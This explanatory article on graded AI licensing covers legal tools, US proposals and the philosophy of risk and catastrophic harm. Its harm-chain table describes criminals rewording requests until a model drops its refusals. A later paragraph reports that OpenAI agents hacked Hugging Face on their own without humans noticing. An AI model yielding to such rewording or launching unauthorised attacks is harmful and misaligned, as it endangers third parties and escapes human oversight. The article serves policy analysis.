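# Graded licensing of AI capabilities by probability and severity of harm

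## What is graded licensing of AI capabilities?

Graded licensing of AI capabilities is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies and individuals to get a government's permission to build, release or use certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The requirements would be stricter the more likely a system is to contribute to harming people and the worse that harm would be. A program that sorts holiday photographs would need no permission. A model that can break into the control software of a power grid might need one licence before its developer trains it and another before anyone outside the company can use it.

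Most of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### How a licence differs from other legal tools

A licence is permission that someone must get from a regulator before starting an activity. The regulator grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as a legal ban on an activity that the licence lifts for its holder. For example, a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait while officials review the file and possibly inspect the factory. If the agency never answers, the company may not sell the vaccine. A ban that holds until the regulator acts is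 a fairly reliable sign of a licence.

Notification requires much less. The person tells the authority what they are doing and carries on. Registration puts more information on file, often for a fee and with a duty to keep the entry current, but Guha and colleagues describe it as closer to ticking a box, a way for government to monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong. The names are not reliable, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing the costs and benefits of its use, so this registration is in effect a licence.

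A general safety duty binds everyone who carries out an activity, whether or not they need permission for it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 Guidance for Notifications Registrations and Consents* that employers who work with ionising radiation must keep exposures as low as reasonably practicable. The same regulations also require notification, registration or consent.

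Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, when the injured person sues and a court decides who pays. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for AI licensing to the worry that such a rule may be the wrong one if the harm could be severe enough.

Under an outright ban, unlike a licensing system, no one can apply for permission. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). They define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans.

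Several American proposals of 2026 would give the government a power to stop AI companies, which resembles licensing but isn't the same. The Frontier Act, a House bill described by WLRN, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a bill with a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act under that draft, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. Under both bills, a company may proceed unless the government makes the case for stopping it, whereas a licence applicant has to make its case before it can start.

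### Probability, severity and tiers

Probability here means the chance that a system contributes to a particular harm over a stated period, such as a year. Severity means how bad the harm is if it happens, which a regulator might count in deaths, injuries or money. Expected harm is each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity, added up over all the possible harms.

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

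Suppose, with invented figures, that one system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 1 in a million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000. The expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year for both, but that isn't enough to decide whether the same rules should apply to them.

Lawmakers have so far found severity much easier to specify than probability. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft of June 2026 defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, with no numerical threshold for probability. The harm must also come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without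 meaningful human oversight.

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. In 2023, an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave students without scientific training an hour with chatbots to see whether the chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The answers alarmed many people, but Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If that comparison is right, the chatbots added little risk, even though the harm in question was enormous. But the comparison only covered the chatbots of 2023, so it can't establish how much risk the much stronger models of 2026 add. Marginal risk has to be measured again whenever the model or the alternatives to it change.

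A tier is a category of systems that face the same licensing requirements. HSE's *Ionising radiation* describes a simple three-tier system in radiation law. Employers notify the regulator of low-risk work, apply for a registration for medium-risk work, and apply for consent for high-risk work. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, a regulator can also vary other things, including how long an authorisation lasts, how thoroughly officials review the application, how often inspectors visit and how severely the regulator punishes a breach.

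### From a capability to an injury

AI models mostly harm people indirectly. Downstream harm occurs after a system leaves its developer's control, usually through the actions of users, thieves or the system itself. Several things have to go wrong in sequence before anyone is hurt, and a regulator could intervene at any step.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) includes the exploitation of safety-critical software among the capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to regulate. A model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals run would have this capability.

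| Link | What happens | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | After training, the model can write working attacks on hospital software | Require tests for dangerous capabilities during training, or refuse the training run |
| Access | A criminal gang subscribes to the model, steals it, or downloads a copy that the developer published | Demand protection against theft and identity checks on customers; require a licence before publication |
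| Intention | The gang wants a ransom | Reserve the capability for vetted users; prosecute extortion |
| Safeguards | The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, but the gang rewords them until it complies | Make outside experts attack the safeguards before release; make the developer watch for misuse afterwards |
| Target | A hospital runs outdated software and keeps no offline backups | Order hospitals to patch and back up their systems |
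| Injury | The emergency department closes, an ambulance drives on to a hospital further away, and a stroke patient dies | Require emergency plans; collect incident reports and tighten the licence |

The access link matters a great deal because frontier models cost far more to train than to use. Many more people can therefore misuse one than could build one, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. Open weights make this problem worse, because once a developer releases a model's trained parameters, it can no longer control or recall copies. The intention link is hard to judge because a hospital's own security team might type exactly the request that the gang types, and the developer often can't see the context that separates them.

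The probability of harm can also be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of each link in the chain. Suppose the model has the capability, and there is a 1 in 2 chance that a gang with bad intentions gets access to it in a given year. If the safeguards then fail 1 time in 5, the attack finds a vulnerable hospital 1 time in 4, and a patient dies 1 time in 10, these invented figures give a 1 in 400 chance of a death that year. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total, whichever link a regulator works on. In practice, though, attackers adapt. A gang that loses access to one model may buy another, and a gang that finds one hospital well defended may attack a different one.

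Costs also differ between links, and the best one to control may not involve AI. On biological weapons, Guha and colleagues suggest asking which is likely to multiply fastest: openly available models, laboratories that can manufacture pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials. If models are, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may work better than controlling the models.

Some chains of events that lead to harm involve no malicious user, so checks on customers do not prevent them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) from the developer OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN reports that two members of Congress cited the incident as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks on their own, without humans noticing.

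### What a regulator could license

"Licensing AI" can mean at least six different things, depending on who or what needs the permission.

A regulator could license the developer, much as governments license banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026 would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to have its charter approved by Congress, and smaller companies to get one from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). These charter rules sort companies by their value rather than by the danger of what they make, but the framework would separately require federal approval for high-risk systems before release.

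A licence for a training run applies before the model exists. The argument for requiring a licence that early is that thieves can steal a model its developer never meant to release, or a company can use a dangerous model internally and never deploy it widely. A licence for the model itself would cover keeping and running it, inside or outside the company. A release licence covers only making the model available, and most of the proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed were of this kind.

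A regulator could also license a single capability. The developer could then offer everyone the model with, say, its ability to attack software switched off, and would need permission to switch it on. Finally, a regulator could license the user, as some American states do with gun owners, who must pass a safety course and a background check. A user licence would suit the hospital example quite well, since it would give the vetted security team access to the capability and keep it from the gang, unless someone stole the model.

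A regulator can combine these options. Smith outlines a sequence in which Microsoft holds a licence for the data centre, OpenAI obtains a second to train a model there, and OpenAI then applies for a third to deploy it. A regulator could instead issue a single licence at the outset and attach conditions to every later stage. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse the licence if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

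Each of these schemes needs a threshold above which its requirement applies. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do; one proposal that Guha and colleagues cite would have covered models scoring at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of given severity, such as a 1 in a million chance per year of killing a thousand people.

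### The 2023 proposals

AI licensing became a prominent idea in American politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He also said the agency should be able to revoke licenses.

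The Washington Times (2023) quoted Altman suggesting "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing lets a government refuse permission and registration usually doesn't, so the written version left room for a far weaker regime than the headlines suggested.

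The next month, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". On September 8, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman, announced a framework for legislation whose first item was licensing, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

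The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. An independent body could audit applicants. The framework also keeps liability, giving injured people a right to sue. It is only loosely graded, because a model is either covered or not, and the text sets no probability or severity of harm at which coverage starts.

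Even so, the licensing proposals of 2023 were already roughly graded, because their supporters mostly wanted licences only for the riskiest activities. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether licensing was warranted yet, but they expected frontier regulation to fall on a handful of well-resourced companies and to place little or no burden on anyone else. The main reason for limiting licences is that a review takes up applicants' and officials' time, which small companies can spare less easily than large ones, and most AI systems could not do enough damage to justify it. This reasoning already implies two tiers, one with a licence and one without. Supporters of graded licensing extend it to several tiers and try to specify what should separate them.

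### Three questions

The case for graded licensing depends partly on whether restrictions should increase with the probability and severity of harm, or whether other considerations, such as a system's benefits or the responsibility of the person who misuses it, matter more.

It is unclear whether anyone can measure an AI system's risk well enough to put it in a tier. Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that machine learning research had no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. They added that a model can gain capabilities after a regulator has assessed it, through further training or connection to other software.

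Even with such a measurement, a regulator might be unable to act on it. Smith notes that experts in machine learning work mainly in companies and universities. The agency would also have to move about as fast as the industry. In the United States, the Constitution limits what it could do. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. Legal authority doesn't guarantee enforcement. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delay. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, yet federal health officials avoided punishing anyone.

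## Does a higher probability of harming people strengthen the case for restriction?

Graded licensing depends on the moral claim that the state has more reason to restrict an activity when it is more likely to harm people, and when the harm would be worse. Few moral philosophers reject this claim outright, but many would qualify it. Some care most about the chance that any particular person gets hurt, and others about how many people get hurt overall, so they can disagree about which activities the state has more reason to restrict.

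### From harm to risk

The usual starting point is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may use law or force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason.

Most activities that governments regulate haven't hurt anyone when the regulation applies. A drunk driver who gets home safely has injured nobody. If the principle covered only conduct that does harm, the police couldn't stop drunk drivers until they hurt someone.

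Judging conduct only by its outcome would be useless to a regulator, who has to answer an applicant before anyone knows the outcome. It also gives implausible verdicts on past decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load unless engineers reinforce it. They don't bother, and the bridge happens to hold. If only outcomes counted, the engineers made the right decision, which almost nobody believes.

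Mill's wording is broader than the slogan. In the passage Ribeiro quotes in *The Harm Principle* (2017), Mill requires that conduct be "calculated to produce evil to someone else" before it is restricted, and in Victorian English "calculated to" often meant "likely to". Later in *On Liberty*, he lets the law deal with "a definite risk of damage". But he doesn't say how large the risk has to be, or whether a small chance of a disaster counts for as much as a large chance of a minor injury.

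The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to fill this gap. Feinberg (1978), in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, stated the principle so that it covered the "unreasonable risk of harm" as well as harm itself. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he then worked out rules for a legislator who has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Without such rules, as Feinberg explains in *Harm to Self* (1986), the principle is so vague that there may be no way even in principle to apply it to minor or moderately probable harms. In outline, his rules on risk are:

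- The worse a possible harm would be, the less likely it has to be before the law may prohibit the conduct that threatens it.
- The likelier a harm is, the less serious it has to be.
- The greater the risk, counting gravity and probability together, the less reasonable it is to accept.
- The more valuable the conduct is, to the person doing it and to everyone else, the more reasonable it is to run the risk.

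Bees kept in a suburban garden will almost certainly sting a neighbour at some point in the summer, but by Feinberg's rules the case for prohibiting them is weak, because a sting is usually a minor harm and the bees pollinate the neighbours' fruit trees. A deadly, contagious virus grown in a hobbyist's garage will probably never escape, but if it did it could kill thousands of people, and the hobbyist gains little beyond satisfaction. The case for prohibition is therefore strong even if the probability of escape is very low.

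Now suppose a vaccine laboratory grows the same virus. The possible harm is just as grave, but the laboratory has sealed rooms and trained staff, and its work is far more valuable. A blanket ban would stop the vaccine research, while blanket permission would allow the work in the garage. Feinberg noticed a similar problem with drinking and gun ownership, which are usually harmless on any one occasion but do a lot of harm in total. He called licensing the "middle road" for such activities in a note to *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, and added that it often has "severe difficulties of its own".

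A legislator can work out from the rules that a tenfold rise in probability strengthens the case for prohibition, but not whether it makes up for a tenfold fall in severity. The rules also concern criminal law. A licence restricts a successful applicant less than a criminal ban would, so a risk too small to justify a ban might still justify requiring a licence, although an unsuccessful applicant faces a ban.

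*Harm Principles* describes Feinberg as starting from a presumption in favour of liberty, which only certain kinds of reason can rebut. A licence reverses that presumption by putting the burden of proof on the applicant, so on Feinberg's view a legislature would need a good reason to require one, and a merely conceivable risk of harm would rarely be enough.

### Ten million small risks

Suppose that a power station's fumes give each of the ten million people in a region a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year.

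10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. Each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but it is practically certain that someone in the region will die. Both are correct measures of how probable the harm is, so a licensing rule has to specify which one it uses.

Suppose also that the station saves each resident $20 a year on electricity, and each would pay $10 a year to eliminate the risk. These figures are invented, but regulators make comparisons like this.

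On the expected-harm view, a regulator weighs the $200 million in savings against the value residents place on the risk, which is $100 million, or $10 million per expected death. The station may therefore run, but if its owners could prevent the deaths for less than $10 million each, the regulator should make them do so. American courts apply a similar test, the Hand formula, when they decide whether someone was negligent. Doubling either each resident's risk or the number of residents doubles the expected deaths. This view therefore gives graded licensing its most straightforward support, and it is close to standard practice among risk analysts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety introduced "risk" as a name for expected harm, and some analysts now regard this as the only correct use of the word.

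The problem with adding up expected deaths is that the total doesn't depend on who bears the risk. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a decision-maker can expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the first. Many people would think it fairer to spread the danger, even if that meant slightly more expected deaths.

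Contractualists object to adding up harms across people. The best-known version of their theory, in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds roughly that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and most contractualists compare objections one pair at a time, so ten people with the same objection don't outweigh one person with a stronger one. Contractualists disagree about what a person's objection is when an act only risks harming them.

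Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects before anyone is harmed. Every resident near the power station gets $20 in return for a risk they would accept for $10. On this view, nobody has a complaint, so the station may run even though it will almost certainly kill someone.

The result changes if the owners keep the savings. Suppose a thousand owners make $200,000 each. A resident can now complain about a one-in-a-million risk with nothing in return, but an owner can complain about losing $200,000, which is probably the larger complaint. The station still runs, and it would still run if it exposed a hundred million people, for a hundred expected deaths, because no individual resident's complaint would have grown. The expected-harm calculation would then oppose running it, with $1 billion in harm against $200 million in benefit.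 So a version of contractualism that considers only people's complaints beforehand supports stricter rules as the risk *to each person* rises, but not as the number of people at risk rises. That is a serious weakness when the activity is software with users all over the world. Frick accepts that morality includes more than individual complaints, and that the total number of deaths can matter too.

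Another difficulty is that better information can change the verdict. If a genetic test could identify in advance the ten residents whom the fumes would kill, each of them would have a complaint about certain death, and the station would have to close. The station would kill the same number of people with or without the test, so it is odd for the test to make so much difference. A defender of Frick can reply that the station is justifiable to each resident only while it is a good bet for them, and after the test it is no longer a good bet for those ten.

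The alternative is to judge the risk by its outcome. Ten people will die, and each could object to losing their life so that other people could save $20. Nobody who would lose the savings has nearly as large a complaint, so the station must close, even when everybody shares in the savings. But the same reasoning seems to rule out air travel and most large building projects, since engineers know that these will kill somebody.

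In 1998, Scanlon held that a victim's complaint is just as strong when the death was unlikely, but that probability affects how much care people have to take. He argued that banning every activity with a foreseeable death would burden everyone's life enormously, so people could reasonably reject such a principle in favour of one that required precautions. He later moved towards judging people's prospects before the outcome is known. Even on his earlier view, a more probable harm calls for more precautions, which a graded licence can require.

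If the station instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million residents at once, expected deaths would still be ten and each resident's risk would be the same. Whether the risk of everyone dying at once deserves extra weight is a separate question.

### A right not to be put at risk

Another approach starts from rights. If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be put in danger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation.

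If any chance of harming someone were enough to justify restriction, ordinary life would be impossible. Someone who drives through a town slightly raises every pedestrian's chance of dying. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) discusses similar puzzles, in which even making toast can be a problem because it adds to the chance that a neighbour dies in a fire. Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would create "a society of stalemates", since each resident could veto everyone else's driving.

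A rights theory could set a minimum probability, such as one in a million, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the rights tradition, which holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size of harm, it is unclear why there should be a minimum probability.

A minimum also fails when small risks add up. If a thousand power stations each impose a one-in-a-million risk of death this year on the same people, the rule permits every station. But together they give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which the rule would not allow a single station to impose. Huemer (2010) identifies a general form of this problem in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Theories that give some reasons absolute priority over others tend to become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical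 when applied to risk. An absolute rule hardly ever applies if it counts only harm that is certain, and it applies to everything if it counts any chance of harm. Licensing tiers have the same problem whenever a company can split a dangerous activity into several smaller ones.

Nozick's own proposal was to allow prohibition with compensation. In his example, neighbours may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, because a seizure at the wheel could kill someone. But driving is an ordinary and important part of most people's lives, so the neighbours have to compensate that person for the disadvantage, for instance by contributing to the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette with strangers. Nozick didn't think it was enough to permit everything and pay the injured afterwards, partly because people who escape injury may still have lived in fear.

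On this account, the residents could close the power station but would probably owe its owners compensation, since generating electricity is a normal and useful business. A company refused a licence to train a frontier model would have a weaker claim to compensation, because hardly anyone else trains such models. The account fits poorly with actual licensing, in which the state rarely pays the people it turns down.

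Others think the right against risk is real but can be overridden. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, begins with facts that a theory of rights should accommodate. People need consent to impose some risks but not others, and they may have to compensate anyone they injure. It is hard to say when the right can be overridden. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a person may impose a risk as part of a fair exchange. For example, I may drive near you because you may drive near me. More generally, he suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

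Hansson's account gives a plausible answer to both versions of the example. In the first version, the residents get cheaper electricity, so the station is acceptable if its risks and benefits fit into a fair system overall. In the second, the owners keep the savings, so the residents get nothing in exchange for breathing the fumes. Probability still matters, since a larger risk needs a larger benefit in return, but so does who receives the benefit. A regulator who followed Hansson would therefore ask whether the people whom an AI system endangers can use it or otherwise gain from it. This is hard to establish because people disagree about how to compare unlike risks and benefits.

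John Oberdiek has tried to explain why imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows. Suppose a man digs a concealed pit on one of two paths through a wood, and a walker happens to take the other path. She isn't hurt and never finds out. On Oberdiek's account, the man has still wronged her by narrowing her safe options, because having such options is part of living an autonomous life. The power station is worse than the pit in one respect, because the residents can't avoid the fumes without moving away. But a one-in-a-million risk restricts a person's life very little, and most people run far larger risks for convenience. Oberdiek's account is better at explaining why the residents have a complaint than at measuring how strong it is.

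Martin Smith challenges the scaling claim more radically. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from whether it would be a normal consequence of what someone did. If making toast burns down a building, people look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring. If someone dies in a game of Russian roulette played with a million-chamber revolver, the death was very unlikely but needs no special explanation, since every chamber was equally likely to come up. If rights depend on normality in this sense, the player may wrong his victim even when the person making toast imposes the larger risk. This view fits common reactions to the two cases, but it would be a strange basis for public policy by itself, because a regulator who ignored the larger risk would let more people die.

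### Harcourt's objection

If almost every activity imposes some risk, a rule that lets the state restrict any risky activity lets it restrict almost anything. Harcourt (1999) argues in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the harm principle has already become such a rule in practice.

Harcourt's article opens in Chicago, where fourteen neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores. The mayor talked about home values, children and the quality of life, whereas campaigners in an earlier period might have argued that drinking was immoral. Harcourt finds the same change from moral arguments to arguments about harm in debates about pornography, prostitution and street disorder. In the debate about drugs, prohibitionists point to the harm done by drug use, and reformers to the harm done by the war on drugs.

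In 1959 the English judge Patrick Devlin argued for keeping homosexual acts illegal, partly because he thought immorality could make society disintegrate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence, and compared his claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart could use the harm principle to exclude a whole category of laws because their supporters couldn't point to a plausible harm. Harcourt argues that supporters of such laws now nearly always can. When both sides can point to a plausible harm, they disagree about which harm is worse, and the harm principle provides no method for deciding.

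The argument applies directly to AI. Someone could identify and stalk a stranger using a program made for sorting holiday photographs. With enough imagination, a regulator could describe how any system might lead to injury. If every system that could contribute to harm needed a licence, none would be exempt, and all the practical decisions would depend on how the regulator ranked the harms.

Harcourt grants in a note that Feinberg excludes minor harms and discusses probability, but adds that this doesn't settle a contest between two serious harms. He quotes Feinberg as saying that the legislator must then use "his own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". Feinberg's concession is a problem for anyone who hopes to determine an AI system's tier by calculation.

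Still, Harcourt's argument weakens a yes-or-no test of harm more than a graded one. Under a graded system, regulators estimate how likely the stalking is and how much the program adds to what a stalker could do anyway. If both are low, the photo sorter stays in the lowest tier. Requiring a probability can therefore restore some of the limit that Harcourt thinks the principle has lost, provided that regulators insist on evidence, as Hart did.

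Regulators also have to choose how much evidence to require. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, or reporting effects that don't exist. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should worry more about a false negative, or missing a real defect, so it delays the flight even on evidence too weak to support a claim in a science textbook. The precautionary principle extends this reasoning to suspected dangers to health and the environment. But a regulator that accepts weak evidence for every suspected harm returns to the situation Harcourt describes.

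### When someone else does the harm

A bar owner might never start a fight, and the customers who do are adults who could have gone home. Much of the downstream harm from AI would likewise result from other people's choices. One might conclude that the probability of harm should count for less against the person who supplied the means.

Suppose a company sells a product to ten million customers, and one customer in a million uses it to murder someone. The expected number of deaths is ten, as it was for the power station, so on the expected-harm view the two cases are equally serious. But the power station's owners kill people by running it, whereas here the killing is done by ten customers and not by the company. A ban would also take the product away from the other 9,999,990 customers, who have done nothing wrong.

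Mill considered a similar case, the sale of poisons, which have many uses besides murder. He thought the state could regulate their sale but shouldn't make every buyer get a doctor's certificate, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible for legitimate users to obtain. He preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Mill thus took the risk into account even though a murderer's choice came between the sale and the death, but in this case he stopped short of requiring a licence because so many buyers were innocent.

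The philosophical debate about gun control raises similar points. Supporters of control argue that guns are unusually dangerous because their purpose is to injure or threaten, and that widespread ownership predictably leads to more deaths. They also argue that even if owning a gun were a fundamental right, that would not rule out restrictions. Voting is a fundamental right, but states still set a minimum age for it. Freedom of religion is broad, but the state can limit religious conduct that harms others.

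Opponents of gun restrictions reply that most owners never hurt anyone, that criminals will find guns or substitutes regardless of the law, and that some owners use guns to defend themselves. They argue that if the state disarms a woman and an intruder then kills her, the state is partly responsible for her death.

This last argument makes it difficult to discount harm just because another person chose to do it. The intruder chose to kill the woman, just as a murderer chooses to misuse a gun that he bought legally. Someone who thinks the murderer's choice absolves the gun dealer should also think the intruder's choice absolves the state. It is more consistent to count in full both the deaths from disarming people and the deaths from arming them, and then ask which policy leads to fewer. Philosophers who believe in a strong right of self-defence would add that the state may not sacrifice one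 person's means of protection merely because slightly fewer people would die overall.

Suicides account for more than half of gun deaths in the United States, and Mill's harm principle doesn't cover harm that competent adults do to themselves. A case for gun control that rests on Mill has to leave out many of those suicides or argue that people in a suicidal crisis are often not choosing freely.

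The strongest reason for treating another person's choice as special comes from free speech. Kendrick (2019), in *On "Clear and Present Danger"*, points to a contradiction in a dissent by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes wrote that the best test of an idea is whether people come to accept it in open competition with other ideas, but also that government may restrict opinions that create a present danger of immediate evil. If the danger arises because the opinion convinces listeners, the state is punishing the speaker for persuading people, which is how Holmes said ideas should be tested.

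Mill argued that whether speech may be punished depends on the circumstances. A newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because the mob has less time to think and violence is much more likely. A similar distinction would separate an AI model that argues for a violent ideology from one that supplies working instructions for an attack. The first can do harm only by persuading someone, who might well reject the argument. The second helps a person who has already decided to attack, so respect for the audience's judgement gives little reason not to restrict it.

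On balance, whether the harm depends on another person's choice seems to matter more to what form a restriction should take than to how strong the case for it is, because the victim is harmed just as much either way. But if a few bad users cause nearly all the harm, a rule aimed at users burdens fewer innocent people than a rule aimed at the maker, as long as the regulator can tell the users apart. A regulator can sometimes do that when guns are sold through a dealer, but not when a model's weights are openly available, so any control over open weights has to come before the developer publishes them.

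When an AI agent causes harm on its own, no person chose the result, so the developer can't point to someone else's free decision as a reason to discount the risk. Morally, the developer is closer to the power station's owners than to the gun dealer.

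## How should rare but catastrophic harms be weighed?

Imagine a chemical plant with a 1% chance each year of an explosion that kills 100 people, and a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing a virus that kills a million. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, so a regulator who looked only at expected harm would put them in the same tier.

Over a century, the plant has about a 63% chance of at least one explosion. The laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster worse than most wars, and otherwise it will kill no one. The regulator could learn from the plant's accidents but would learn very little from a century without a disaster at the laboratory, because a laboratory a hundred times more dangerous would probably not have one either.

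### Frequency-number lines

Engineers use the term "societal risk" for the chance that a single accident kills many people. They plot it on a frequency-number (FN) curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can then draw a limit line that the curve must not rise above at any value of N.

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the constant C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the constant *a* controls how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises.

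If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Engineers call this limit risk neutral. As Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*, the frequency of a single possible accident multiplied by its deaths is the same wherever it lies on the line. Under this limit, a death has the same moral weight whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others.

If *a* is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. In effect, a death in a disaster that kills 1,000 people counts 1,000 times as much as a death in an accident that kills one. This weighting needs a justification, since a person who dies alone loses just as much as one who dies in a disaster.

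With C = 1 and *a* = 1, the limit is 1/100 for 100 deaths and 1/1,000,000 for a million deaths. The plant and the laboratory are each exactly at their limit.

The Netherlands used a much stricter line for hazardous industrial sites. In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues give it as C = 0.001 and *a* = 2 for each installation. The limit was once in 100,000 years for an accident killing ten or more people, and once in 10 million years for one killing 100 or more.

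- Plant: the limit is 0.001 / 100² = 1 in 10 million. The actual risk is 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times too high.
- Laboratory: the limit is 0.001 / 1,000,000² = 1 in a quadrillion. The actual risk is 1 in a million, which is a billion times too high.

The laboratory could pass only by showing that a release would happen less than once in a quadrillion years, which is roughly 70,000 times the age of the universe. But Dutch officials first developed the line for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, and later extended it to other sites covered by European rules on major accidents, so applying it to a pandemic is a stretch.

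It also wasn't a hard legal limit. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch municipalities and provinces, calls it an orientation value. Officials could approve a site above the line, but they had to give reasons for accepting the risk from any site, even one below it. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in January 2024, no longer prescribes the FN curve. The government had found that the curve didn't match how officials and citizens thought about risk. Authorities must still take the chance of ten or more deaths into account, as Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* explains, but the Act sets no standard value for it. The province of Zuid-Holland planned to keep a reference value in its own rules.

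A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a formula that gives large accidents extra weight, but less than the industrial line does. It adds the expected number of deaths to three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly toll varies around its average.

| Way of weighing | Plant | Laboratory | How much worse the laboratory looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 | No worse |
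| FN line, C = 1, *a* = 1 | On the line | On the line | No worse |
| Expected deaths plus three standard deviations | About 31 | About 3,001 | About 97 times |
| Dutch FN line, C = 0.001, *a* = 2 | 100,000 times over | 1 billion times over | 10,000 times |

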